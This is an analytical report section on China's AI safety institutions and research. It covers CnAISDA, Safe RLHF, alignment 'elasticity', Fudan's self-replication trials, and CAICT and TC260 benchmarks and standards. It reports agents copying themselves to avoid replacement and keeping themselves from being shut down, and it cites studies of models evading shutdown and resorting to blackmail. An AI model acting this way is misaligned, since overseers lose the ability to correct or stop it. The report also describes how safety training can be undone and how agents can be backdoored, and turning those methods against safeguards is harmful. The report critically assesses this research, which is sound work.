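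By September 2026 there was still little public detail about the dialogue. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel argues that both governments should bring in outside expertise from laboratories, universities and think tanks. Kimmel doesn't name CnAISDA, but as a network of such institutions it would be a natural candidate. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models to be near the top of the agenda when Xi met Trump in Washington on September 24. Three weeks later, Concordia AI published a brief on what would come next for the talks.

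The association's absence is unsurprising. Its ambiguous status makes it easy for foreign researchers to meet its members without negotiating with the Chinese government, but also means it can't make promises on the government's behalf.

### Staff, access and independence

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Their AI Frontiers article later that year reported the same, and Geopolitechs had described the association at its start as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. None of these accounts covers 2026. The Tsinghua institute's report on the July workshop identifies every Chinese speaker by a post at a member institution, which suggests that the association still relied on its members' staff. Members have much larger budgets, but these fund the members' own work.

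The table compares CnAISDA with four foreign counterparts.

| Body | Form | Own staff | Tests of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | New government body | Over 100 full-time | Yes |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New government body | Unclear | Yes |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Network of existing bodies | Unclear | Unclear |
| INESIA (France) | Network of existing bodies | Unclear | Unclear |
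| CnAISDA | Network of eight institutions | None apparent | None apparent |

The British staff figure comes from Singer and colleagues, who also put the institute's annual budget at its founding at £50 million, or about $68 million. The staff figure doesn't separate researchers from other employees, but the gap between over 100 people and apparently none still explains much of the difference in output, because a serious evaluation needs people to build the tests, run them and negotiate access with the developer.

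CnAISDA's network structure is less unusual. Canada, France and India also gave the task to groups of existing organisations, so the structure alone doesn't show that China is less serious. CnAISDA's remit is in one respect more ambitious than those of France and India. Its founding document refers to existential risk, whereas neither country discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control when it announced its institute in January 2025.

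CnAISDA differs most from the British and American institutes in its access to unreleased models. Those institutes test systems by working with the companies that build them. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) consider Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. But they find little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its results automatically affect regulatory approval. If the network's strongest member can't demand models, the network is unlikely to be able to either. Chatbot registration gives only regulators access before launch.

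The British and American institutes are part of their governments and depend on government priorities. The American institute lost its founding director soon after Trump took office in 2025, and in June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name, though the institute kept many of its functions. CnAISDA has no separate budget for a new government to cut, but its members depend on the state for money and senior appointments. They are also less independent of industry than the British and American institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI build models themselves, so a joint evaluation under CnAISDA's name could involve members evaluating their own models or a competitor's.

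### What the association is for

Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA matters mainly because of the people it promotes. Its leaders appear sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, and an official platform makes that concern more respectable in China. It also gives foreign institutes a point of contact. They think CnAISDA shows that ideas about AI safety can spread between rival political systems without a treaty, as Chinese experts adapt them to local conditions.

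The Chinese leadership's first priority is economic growth, which limits CnAISDA, and it probably supports the association mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions. Relations with the United States also hold CnAISDA back by making technical cooperation harder. In March 2025, for example, Washington put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but it may discourage American researchers from working with any group that includes BAAI.

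Sceptics think CnAISDA exists almost entirely for diplomacy. Geopolitechs argued soon after the launch that a list of famous institutions means little without an agenda, authority or resources, and that CnAISDA was unlikely to evaluate models in the short term. That prediction has been correct so far. The association's debut abroad and its website also support the sceptical view. The site was only in English and described the association's task as representing China in dialogue with foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues accept most of these facts and disagree with the sceptics mainly about whether a diplomatic body can change policy at home.

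As an early test of this, they proposed looking at how seriously Chinese leaders treated frontier safety at the July 2025 World AI Conference and whether concrete commitments followed. The result was mixed. Safety got its own plenary, but Concordia AI found Premier Li Qiang's public message very similar to the previous year's. The conference's action plan called for shared safety testing and emergency response but did not name anyone to carry them out.

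The leaders' language has since become stronger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a US research institute, quotes Xi calling at the 2026 conference for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. It is hard to credit CnAISDA with this. A Politburo study session had already called for similar systems in April 2025, and Singer and colleagues saw that as a hint that the association's network was influencing the leadership. But Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo that month, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which isn't a member of the association. Zheng warned publicly in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training might escape human control, so concern about the issue extended beyond the network.

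Paul Triolo, who wrote the safety section of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, thinks foreigners have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He argues that the Chinese government deliberately spreads the work among laboratories, universities and standards bodies, as it does with semiconductors and quantum technology. In his view, Shanghai builds the testing tools and Beijing's institutions define the risks. This is a good answer to the charge that China has no capacity to evaluate models, but a weaker defence of CnAISDA, because the specialised work he describes comes from individual institutions, and one of his main examples, Zeng's Beijing institute, is not a member.

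CnAISDA's diplomatic results are also modest. It has brought foreign officials and scientists together with China's leading safety experts at least three times. There seems to be no public record of it joining the international network that excluded China in 2024 or signing an agreement with a foreign institute.

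## University research groups at Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan

CnAISDA's best-known experts are professors, and universities host 20 of the 28 research groups in Concordia AI's latest count. Researchers at Peking University mainly study how to train models to be safe and how long the effects last. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. Tsinghua University also has technical groups, but it matters more for policy and is CnAISDA's hub. Nearly all the experiments below used open-weight models built by others.

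### Peking's Safe RLHF

Yang Yaodong leads Peking's main alignment group and is also BAAI's chief scientist for LLM safety. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, by spring 2024 Yang had written papers on the social side of alignment and on using a weaker model to correct a stronger one. The group's best-known method predates those papers and deals with a conflict within ordinary safety training.

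In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover everything people care about. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. An annotator who can give only one ranking has to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more, and annotators disagree.

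Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split the ranking in two. Annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, to predict people's choices with this formula:

*probability that people find A more helpful than B = σ(R(A) − R(B))*

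The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%.

A second model, the cost model C, learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, except that the more harmful answer gets the higher score. Rankings alone wouldn't be enough here. They fix only the difference between two costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the rankings equally well, and a limit on cost would mean nothing. The team therefore adds a term to the training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) for each answer:

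*−log σ(s × C), where s = +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one*

This term is small when unsafe answers have costs above zero and safe answers have costs below zero, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

Ideally, the chatbot would earn as much reward as possible while no answer to any question had a cost above zero. Training can't guarantee that for every possible answer, so the team limits the average instead:

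*maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0*

The number d is a safety margin that the team chooses in advance. To turn the goal and the limit into a single problem, the team uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as a price on harm and can't be negative:

*minimise over chatbots, and maximise over λ, the quantity: −average R + λ × (average C + d)*

If a chatbot breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ can make the whole quantity arbitrarily large, so that chatbot can't minimize it. If a chatbot stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so a higher λ can't increase the quantity and only the reward matters. For any given λ, the chatbot learns to prefer answers with a high R − λC.

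Suppose a question has two possible answers, with these invented scores.

| Answer | Reward R | Cost C | R − λC when λ = 0.5 | R − λC when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with dangerous steps | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Careful, without them | 3 | −1 | 3.5 | 4 |

The dangerous answer scores higher at λ = 0.5, and the careful one scores higher at λ = 1. The preference changes where 5 − 2λ = 3 + λ, at λ = 2/3.

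Nobody has to guess that number, because λ changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the rule:

*ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average C + d)*

Here α sets the size of each step. If α is 0.1, d is zero, λ starts at 0.5 and the chatbot always gives the dangerous answer, for an average cost of 2, three updates raise λ to 0.55, 0.62 and 0.70. The careful answer now scores higher, and as the chatbot switches to it, the average cost falls below zero and λ starts to fall. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the paper on the accompanying data set, explains that the method divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ because a very large λ could make the training steps erratic.

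The example also shows a weakness of limiting only the average cost. With d at zero, a chatbot that gives the dangerous answer one time in three has an average cost of exactly zero, which is within the limit. It is even the best solution, because it earns more reward than a chatbot that is always careful. A margin of d = 1 would rule it out, but in a real system nobody knows in advance how large the margin has to be. A limit on the average is reasonable for rudeness or bad advice, but poorly suited to answers that could help someone build a weapon, where even one failure may be unacceptable.

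Other researchers have since changed this part of the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

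### How well Safe RLHF worked

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023, and applied the method in three rounds. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the team's test questions harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final version's. Based on people's choices in direct comparisons, the final version's Elo rating (the system used to rank chess players) was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% and 80% of those comparisons, respectively.

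The safety gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because from the second round researchers attacked the chatbot and added successful attacks to its training questions, which would probably have made it safer under any method. A comparison within the first round is better evidence. The team took the same answers, asked annotators for one overall preference, and ran ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed with one another in 62% of cases when giving an overall preference, compared with 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety when they judged the two separately.

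Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values for the penalty for harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved performance on one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 still did worse than a multiplier that changed during training. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, though its ratings in the main comparison were close to human ratings.

Dai and colleagues studied only single questions and answers, not long conversations, and they used a chatbot that was weak even for 2023. The method's relevance to severe risks is also limited because the cost model learns only the harms that annotators can recognise. A crowdworker can see that bomb instructions are dangerous but would miss the toxin sequences in SPIKE-Bench.

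The team released its data, including the attack questions, and acknowledged that someone could use them to train a model with the method's objectives reversed, rewarding cost instead of penalising it. Members of the same group later asked how much effort it takes to undo safety training in general.

### Why safety training can wear off

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a safety-trained model tends to return to its earlier behaviour after further training. They call this elasticity. The claim is about the relative amounts of data in each stage of training, and "resist" doesn't mean that the model has a goal of its own and defends it.

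Prediction and compression are the same task. A model that gives the next word a probability of 1/2 can store that word in one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. Training a model to predict a set of texts therefore also trains it to compress them, and the compressed length measures how well the model fits them.

A model has limited capacity, so it can't fit every text perfectly. Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree in which each path is a possible answer, and assume that a larger model can capture more levels of the tree. If a model learns from several datasets, the probability at each branch is an average weighted by their sizes:

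*combined p = (p₁ × size₁ + p₂ × size₂ + …) ÷ (size₁ + size₂ + …)*

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast collection of ordinary text, uses far more data than alignment does. The theorem concerns what happens when someone adds a small third dataset. The model's fit to both earlier datasets gets worse, but the fit to the alignment data changes faster, by a factor of roughly

*k = size of pretraining data ÷ size of alignment data*

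If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the alignment data loses influence about 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The smaller dataset is the weaker spring, so the same pull stretches it further.

The theorem assumes that the model learns from all the data at once. Real training happens in stages, and the latest stage has an influence out of proportion to its size. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 60% in the pretraining data and zero in an alignment set one-thousandth as large. The weighted average would still be 59.9%, so alignment would hardly work. In practice it works quite well at first, as Safe RLHF's results show. The theorem therefore explains why alignment is fragile better than it predicts how fast alignment disappears. Ji and colleagues name another weakness, their assumption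 that the data follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare.

The first experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model backwards than forwards. The team fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The consistency is impressive, but it may have a simpler cause, since only the later versions had already been in the state they were being trained towards. The experiment also moved models only between stages of fine-tuning, never back to the pretrained model.

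The second experiment is closer to what an attacker would do. The team trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the results with the cost model from Safe RLHF. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more good examples did better at first, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse after training on the bad ones. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the model nearing its pretrained behaviour again.

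This effect, which they call rebound, was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. The size comparison used Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The results fit the theorem less well than the paper suggests. In the theorem, a larger alignment dataset is like a stiffer spring and should change less, but in the experiment the models with the most safety training lost the most. Distance from the pretrained behaviour may matter more than the amount of data.

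If the result holds for current models, a safety test run straight after training shows a model at its safest. A company that fine-tunes the model for its own customers would need to test it again, even if the first score was high. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Ji and colleagues warn that better ways of reversing alignment would make removing a model's protections much cheaper. They suggest cleaning dangerous material out of the pretraining data, though they consider this expensive. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tried a similar solution with Safin-1.5, which collects hazardous knowledge in parts of the network that the developer can delete.

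The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the team could not afford to follow a model through its whole training. The experiments also used ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how quickly the effects of Safe RLHF would wear off.

### Peking's later work

Yang's group moved on to studying deception in AI models in 2025. The updated risk report by Chen and colleagues cites a paper by Ji, Yang and others on reducing deceptive alignment by having a model monitor itself. The group's main safety result of 2026 is the toxin benchmark SPIKE-Bench, which is much more relevant to catastrophic misuse than Safe RLHF was. Its filter works outside the model, so further fine-tuning wouldn't weaken it.

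Other Peking researchers also work on safety. By spring 2024, the university's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab had found that a simple calculation on a model's internal signals could reveal the beliefs the model attributed to different people. Another team, working with the developers of the messaging service WeChat, planted hidden triggers in AI agents that shop online or use software tools, and found that these attacks largely succeeded.

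### Fudan's self-replication experiments

At Fudan, a team in the School of Computer Science under Yang Min directly studied one of the red lines from the Beijing dialogue. For *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues built agents from versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 70 billion parameters. Each agent could run commands on a computer. The team told it to make a running copy of itself, without explaining how, and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if the copy worked independently of the original.

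Pan, Dai and colleagues repeated the test with more models and a harder task in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The agent had to request access to a separate environment using credentials the team supplied, move its files there, install missing software and start the copy. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to see if it replied.

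| | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 2 | 32 |
| Trials per model | 10 | 10 |
| Models that succeeded at least once | 2 | 11 |
| Success rates | Qwen 9 of 10, Llama 5 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| Place for the copy | Same machine | Separate environment on the same server |
| Told to copy itself | Yes | Yes |

The second study lists 11 successful models in its summary and main results but nine in some other passages. It also mentions 30 models in one place and 32 in another. The most likely explanation is that the team added two DeepSeek models late, both of which succeeded, and didn't update every passage.

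Ten trials can show that a model is able to succeed, but they are too few to measure how often it does. Llama succeeded in five of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. The pattern across the 32 models is more informative. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark succeeded more often (the correlation was 0.69), and none below a certain score succeeded. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three of ten trials, so size alone was not decisive.

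None of the agents in the first study refused the instruction. Pan and colleagues infer that neither model had safety training on this subject, which seems right, and they recommend teaching models to refuse. But refusal would be weak protection, because a user could describe the same work as an ordinary software installation without mentioning replication.

Some failures were more basic than the language used to describe them suggests. One agent identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the model it was running on. In three trials, Llama did not account for a copy's need for a running language model. The software around the agents also encouraged persistence, and the published log includes a reminder never to give up until the task was done. Pan and colleagues contrast their results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose tests had found models lacking in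 persistence and planning, but part of the difference may come from the software and the prompts.

### Copying and escape

The obvious objection to both studies is that copying files under permissive instructions is not escape. The agents had their own model's files, permission to run commands, and a suitable machine to move to. Pan and colleagues themselves summarise a more demanding scenario from METR, in which an AI system earns money, buys computing power, installs and improves itself there, and changes its strategy when something fails. The Fudan agents installed themselves and did some of the adapting, but nobody was trying to stop them, and they didn't have to find or pay for a computer.

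Pan and colleagues don't seem to have replied publicly to any named critic, but they answer the objection in their second study. They treat getting resources as a separate ability from replication, and point out that users increasingly give agents access to other machines. They say they told the system to replicate so that they could keep control of the experiment, and that a malicious person could give the same order. They also argue that their test was stricter than earlier ones, because the copy had to have all the functions of the original and so could copy itself in turn. In the earlier tests, OpenAI and DeepMind had asked their systems to install a different, smaller model.

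They also tried to show that an agent would copy itself without being told to. In a file, they told an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B that a new version would replace it, and they asked it to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes. It copied itself to another machine. In another test, they told the agent to prevent its own process from being killed, and it set up a program that restarted it after a shutdown.

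The reply is convincing about the models' ability to copy themselves but much less so about escape. In the upgrade scenario, the request to keep the system running is practically a request for a copy, and Pan and colleagues report successful cases without saying how many attempts failed. The shutdown test was a single run with a direct instruction. All 32 models in the second study were open-weight. A malicious person can already copy such a model without its help, so the extra danger is that copies could spread faster and be harder to remove. For a closed model, the difficult step would be getting the weights out of a guarded data centre, which the experiments did not test.

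This also affects the claim in the title of the first study. The Beijing statement says that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In the main trials the agents had no assistance, but a person had explicitly told them to replicate. The claim that they crossed the line without approval therefore depends on the upgrade scenario, which is the weakest evidence in either study.

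*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, rates the March 2025 study as "weakly plausible" evidence that AI can replicate autonomously. It contrasts the study with one by Black and colleagues from the same year, which tested many separate skills and found that models fell short. Both studies can be right, because an agent may manage a complete but easy replication and still fail at the harder skills it would need outside a laboratory. According to the review, neither study shows an AI system sustaining itself through a realistic series of challenges, such as finding resources and avoiding detection.

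The experiments influenced later tests. Chen and colleagues present the Shanghai laboratory's test, in which nobody asks the agent to replicate, as going beyond them. The models Fudan tested are now far behind the frontier. By late 2026, it was no longer surprising that a model could carry out an easy replication, and the open questions were about guarded systems and unprompted attempts.

### Fudan's other researchers

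Fudan's natural language processing group is separate from the replication team. By spring 2024 it had published on unlearning, on hidden watermarks in AI-generated text, on aligning agents with social norms, and on ToolSword, a framework for finding safety problems in how models use software tools.

The university's most visible safety-related publication of 2026 comes from another body, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) reviews the year since China's action plan for global AI governance and was released for the World AI Conference in July. Yao Xu, the center's secretary general, and 12 colleagues find that promoting development has become the main theme of national AI policies while security has lost emphasis. They call for clear red lines on security, but only one of the report's four parts is about security risks.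 Two of the others cover cooperation between rich and developing countries, a priority of Chinese diplomacy. The report is a useful guide to how Chinese policy scholars see the field, but it contains no experiment comparable to the replication studies.

### Three institutions around Tsinghua

"Tsinghua's AI safety work" can refer to the work of technical laboratories, a policy institute or, more loosely, a research institute in Shanghai. These organizations have different leaders and do different things.

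Huang Minlie led the main technical safety work, which two groups carried out in 2024, one on conversational AI and one on foundation models. Huang co-authored Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark for the safety of AI agents that *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites. Agents need their own tests because they can do damage through actions, such as deleting a file or sending money, even when their text is polite.

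Another Tsinghua laboratory, the Statistical AI and Learning Group, produced the clearest early result on groups of agents. It built a team of chatbots to attack a system of cooperating agents, each with its own role. The attackers could target the whole system or a single role. Safety training usually concerns one model talking to one user, and a system of agents has more places where a harmful instruction can enter. With the company RealAI, the laboratory also tested whether manipulated images could mislead Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Those models are long obsolete, but the work on agents has become more relevant because companies now use teams of agents widely.

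The Institute for AI International Governance, under Xue Lan, studies policy and doesn't test models. Its most substantial product is a series of meetings, the International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* reports that the forum had added a session on the safety of advanced AI by 2024. The institute also takes part in unofficial diplomacy, and its leaders have repeatedly expressed concern about extreme risks. It has since helped launch CnAISDA and reported on the July 2026 workshop, but its influence is as hard to trace as BAAI's.

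The third body is the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which is linked to Andrew Yao. Its clearest contribution to AI safety so far is helping to launch CnAISDA. No major technical safety result seems to carry the institute's name, but some of its researchers may publish under Tsinghua's name, which would make the institute look less active than it is.

Yao has recently emphasized testing. The work on benchmarks and automated evaluation that Yao presented at the July workshop appears to be Tsinghua's main technical safety project of 2026. Automation would especially help a university, because new models come out faster than a few students can test them by hand. But an automated judge can miss the same dangers as the model it judges.

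### How academic careers shape the research

Professors choose the direction of this research, but students probably do most of the daily work. Safe RLHF lists four equal contributors and *Language Models Resist Alignment* lists five. Both papers list Yang last, the usual position for a senior scientist. At Fudan's governance center, eight of the 13 contributors to the 2026 report are research assistants. Doctoral students have only a few years to produce results under their own names. This favours projects that a small team can finish in months, such as a benchmark, an attack or a new training method for a small model, over projects that might take three years and yield no results.

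Researchers are also under pressure to produce new results, because conferences and journals prefer them to replications. Pan and colleagues describe their findings as the first of their kind several times, although a duller next step, such as running the upgrade scenario 100 times with different wording, might have been more useful. Outside assessments add to this pressure. Under Concordia AI's criteria, a group that spent a year checking other people's results could drop off its list of key groups.

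Researchers can also gain more attention from a striking claim than from a careful account of what a test left out, as the Fudan team's web page shows. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* presents the same result both as a milestone on the way to AGI, with possible uses in exploring planets, and as a red line that may threaten humanity. It credits a "novel capability elicitation technique", while the second study describes the agent software as generic. The page also lists press coverage and calls CeSIA, a French safety organisation, the "France AI Safety Institute", although the French government's institute is INESIA. None of this makes the experiments wrong.

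Cost further narrows the groups' choice of projects. Dai and colleagues call their costs substantial, and paid annotators $7 to $9 an hour to label answers. Ji and colleagues couldn't afford to test elasticity through all of pretraining and alignment. Both teams therefore used small models, and it is uncertain whether their results apply to large ones. Short grants would also narrow the choice, because a group that must soon reapply needs results to show. This is plausible but unproven, since there is little public evidence on how long these groups' grants last.

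Long-term work is still possible under these pressures. Yang's group reused the cost model from Safe RLHF to measure elasticity, and moved from studying harmful text to studying deception and toxins over about three years. A professor can pursue one question as students come and go, as long as each stage produces a paper. Research that can't be divided into publishable stages is most likely to suffer, such as following one large model from pretraining to release, or testing a system whose owner won't allow the results to be published.

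## Government-affiliated testers and standards bodies

CAICT, which is under the industry ministry, tests models and issues certificates, and TC260 drafts national standards. University groups can publish findings but can't certify products or write national standards. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, falls between these two bodies and the universities because it does research but was founded by the city.

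### How CAICT's assessments work

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with China's AI industry alliance. In January 2026, CAICT reported that more than 30 organisations were participating and that the benchmark had over a million test items. The tests use more than 20 kinds of attack and cover red lines, data security and social ethics. The red lines seem to be mainly legal limits on what a model may produce, unlike those of the Beijing dialogue, which concern catastrophic risks.

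Companies take part by answering a public call, and issue #351 of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI describes the one for 2026. After companies register, CAICT runs the tests in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. The call has five categories and includes tests of the safety of coding models, the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models, and the safety of AI smartphones. One test measures how much coding an AI system does on its own.

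| Round | What CAICT tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | Above 10% in all 15 language models |
| July 2025 | 15 open-source coding models | 11 rated medium or high risk |
| First quarter of 2026 | AI agents on phones and other devices | Little harmful content, but many agents failed to refuse unsafe tasks |
| June and July 2026 | Products in five categories | Certificates and published results planned |

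A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register. CAICT also anonymises most of its results, so a customer often can't tell which model did badly. Ding nevertheless called the benchmark the clear standout for regular updates among three Chinese safety evaluations he reviewed in 2025.

In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the new version added tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. It also added a "frontier safety" category, which covers deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks, and Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

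### The results for coding models

CAICT's most detailed published results are for models that write software. It tested 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu AI's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It built the tests from code in real open-source projects and added malicious instructions. The test set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 kinds of task and 13 methods of attack.

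Issue #24 of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that one model was rated "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. The worst results came when a user described a program in ordinary language. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Under more advanced attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

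These figures show that the models' refusals were weak, but they do not measure how much the models would help a criminal. To measure that, CAICT would need to compare people using the models with people using a search engine. Writing attack code is also only part of an attack, as the Shanghai laboratory's cyber tests showed. But all 15 models were open-source, so anyone can retrain them to refuse less, and the refusal rates may overstate how well they resist a determined attacker.

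Other results are harder to interpret. CAICT reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content security risk. The finding resembles the Shanghai laboratory's observation that models write out sensitive material while thinking, but CAICT treated it as a problem of content control.

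### Why CAICT ranked loss of control low

CAICT published the full coding results in November 2025, alongside a 58-page report on AI safety. The report proposes ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. A severe harm that current systems already cause gets high priority, while a data leak from a company's chatbot gets medium priority because it is likely but less severe.

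CAICT rates loss of control over artificial general intelligence as "medium-low". It accepts that the harm would be very severe, but considers such a loss unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The ranking is reasonable for a body that has to decide what to test this year, but the method has two weaknesses. First, the harm is unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so the method partly counts the same fact twice. Second, it can undervalue extreme harm. A harm 1,000 times as severe as a data leak but 100 times less likely would still cause ten times as much damage on average.

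Some of CAICT's evidence on frontier risks is also weak. The November report cites conversation between AI agents in a non-human language as a sign of self-awareness, although two programs can exchange an efficient code without being aware of anything. The report doesn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president had spoken about them publicly.

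CAICT uses better evidence in its January 2026 report. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, a US group, in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 tests despite an explicit instruction to allow it. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one test scenario. The methods it recommends for detecting deception, such as confusing a model about whether it is in a test, come almost entirely from Western laboratories. But CAICT still places AI that surpasses human intelligence in the distant future.

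### A second benchmark from the industry ministry

In July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another body under the industry ministry and separate from CAICT, began building a safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre published its call for companies and experts on July 13 with a deadline of the next day, so it may already have had partners in mind.

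The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. The centre argued that existing frameworks don't meet the needs of safety governance, although CAICT, under the same ministry, had updated its own benchmark five months earlier.

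The plan specifies 31 risks in five categories, and China's national standards for generative AI also list 31 main risks. The match is probably deliberate, because the centre wants a standardised platform that helps companies comply. If the two lists are the same, the benchmark will mostly test whether models meet existing rules and add little on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

### Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing

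The Beijing city government backed the institute's founding in September 2024. In early 2026, while several government agencies were warning users about the open-source agent program OpenClaw, the institute released a security audit tool for it. Such a tool can find unsafe settings or add-ons in a particular installation, a more immediate use of safety research than most benchmarks.

Zeng's international work deals more directly with severe risks. In November 2025, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference with contributions from about 40 experts. They proposed joint limits on using AI in work on weapons of mass destruction and missiles, shared testing platforms, and emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments or halting a model's deployment.

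The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, organises the conference, so the report had a good route to the relevant officials. Concordia AI thought it could shape the regulator's views. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

### TC260's AI safety working group

TC260 works under the Standardization Administration of China. Until 2026, a group on emerging technologies handled most of TC260's AI safety work, along with subjects such as quantum computing. On March 20, TC260 announced a separate AI Safety Working Group (WG9).

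Zhou Bowen chairs WG9, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT and three security bodies. Zhou and Wei Kai, the vice-chair from CAICT, are also leading figures in CnAISDA. At the first meeting, Zhou suggested that countries explore ways to recognise one another's test results, which would reduce repeated testing and help Chinese companies sell abroad.

In April, TC260 published six priorities for 2026:

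- classifying and grading AI applications by risk
- assessing how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are
- the safety of AI services that imitate people
- the safety of agents
- guardrails, the filters and other controls around a model
- data security and personal information

None of the six explicitly addresses biological misuse or deception. Agent safety is the closest to frontier risk, and a standard on guardrails could also help prevent dangerous uses. TC260 probably chose subjects that companies already needed guidance on, since a committee can standardise a test only when enough people agree on how to run it.

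WG9 also has the longer-term task of proposing an overall system of AI safety standards. In January 2025, TC260 published a first blueprint for carrying out its 2024 governance framework. By April 2026, it had updated the framework but not the blueprint. A new blueprint would be a better guide to WG9's intentions than Zhou's speech, because it would list the standards the group plans to write.

WG9's membership extends beyond government bodies. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that Concordia AI has joined WG9. Concordia can therefore describe the group's work with a member's knowledge, but no longer as an outside observer.

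### Three versions of the governance framework

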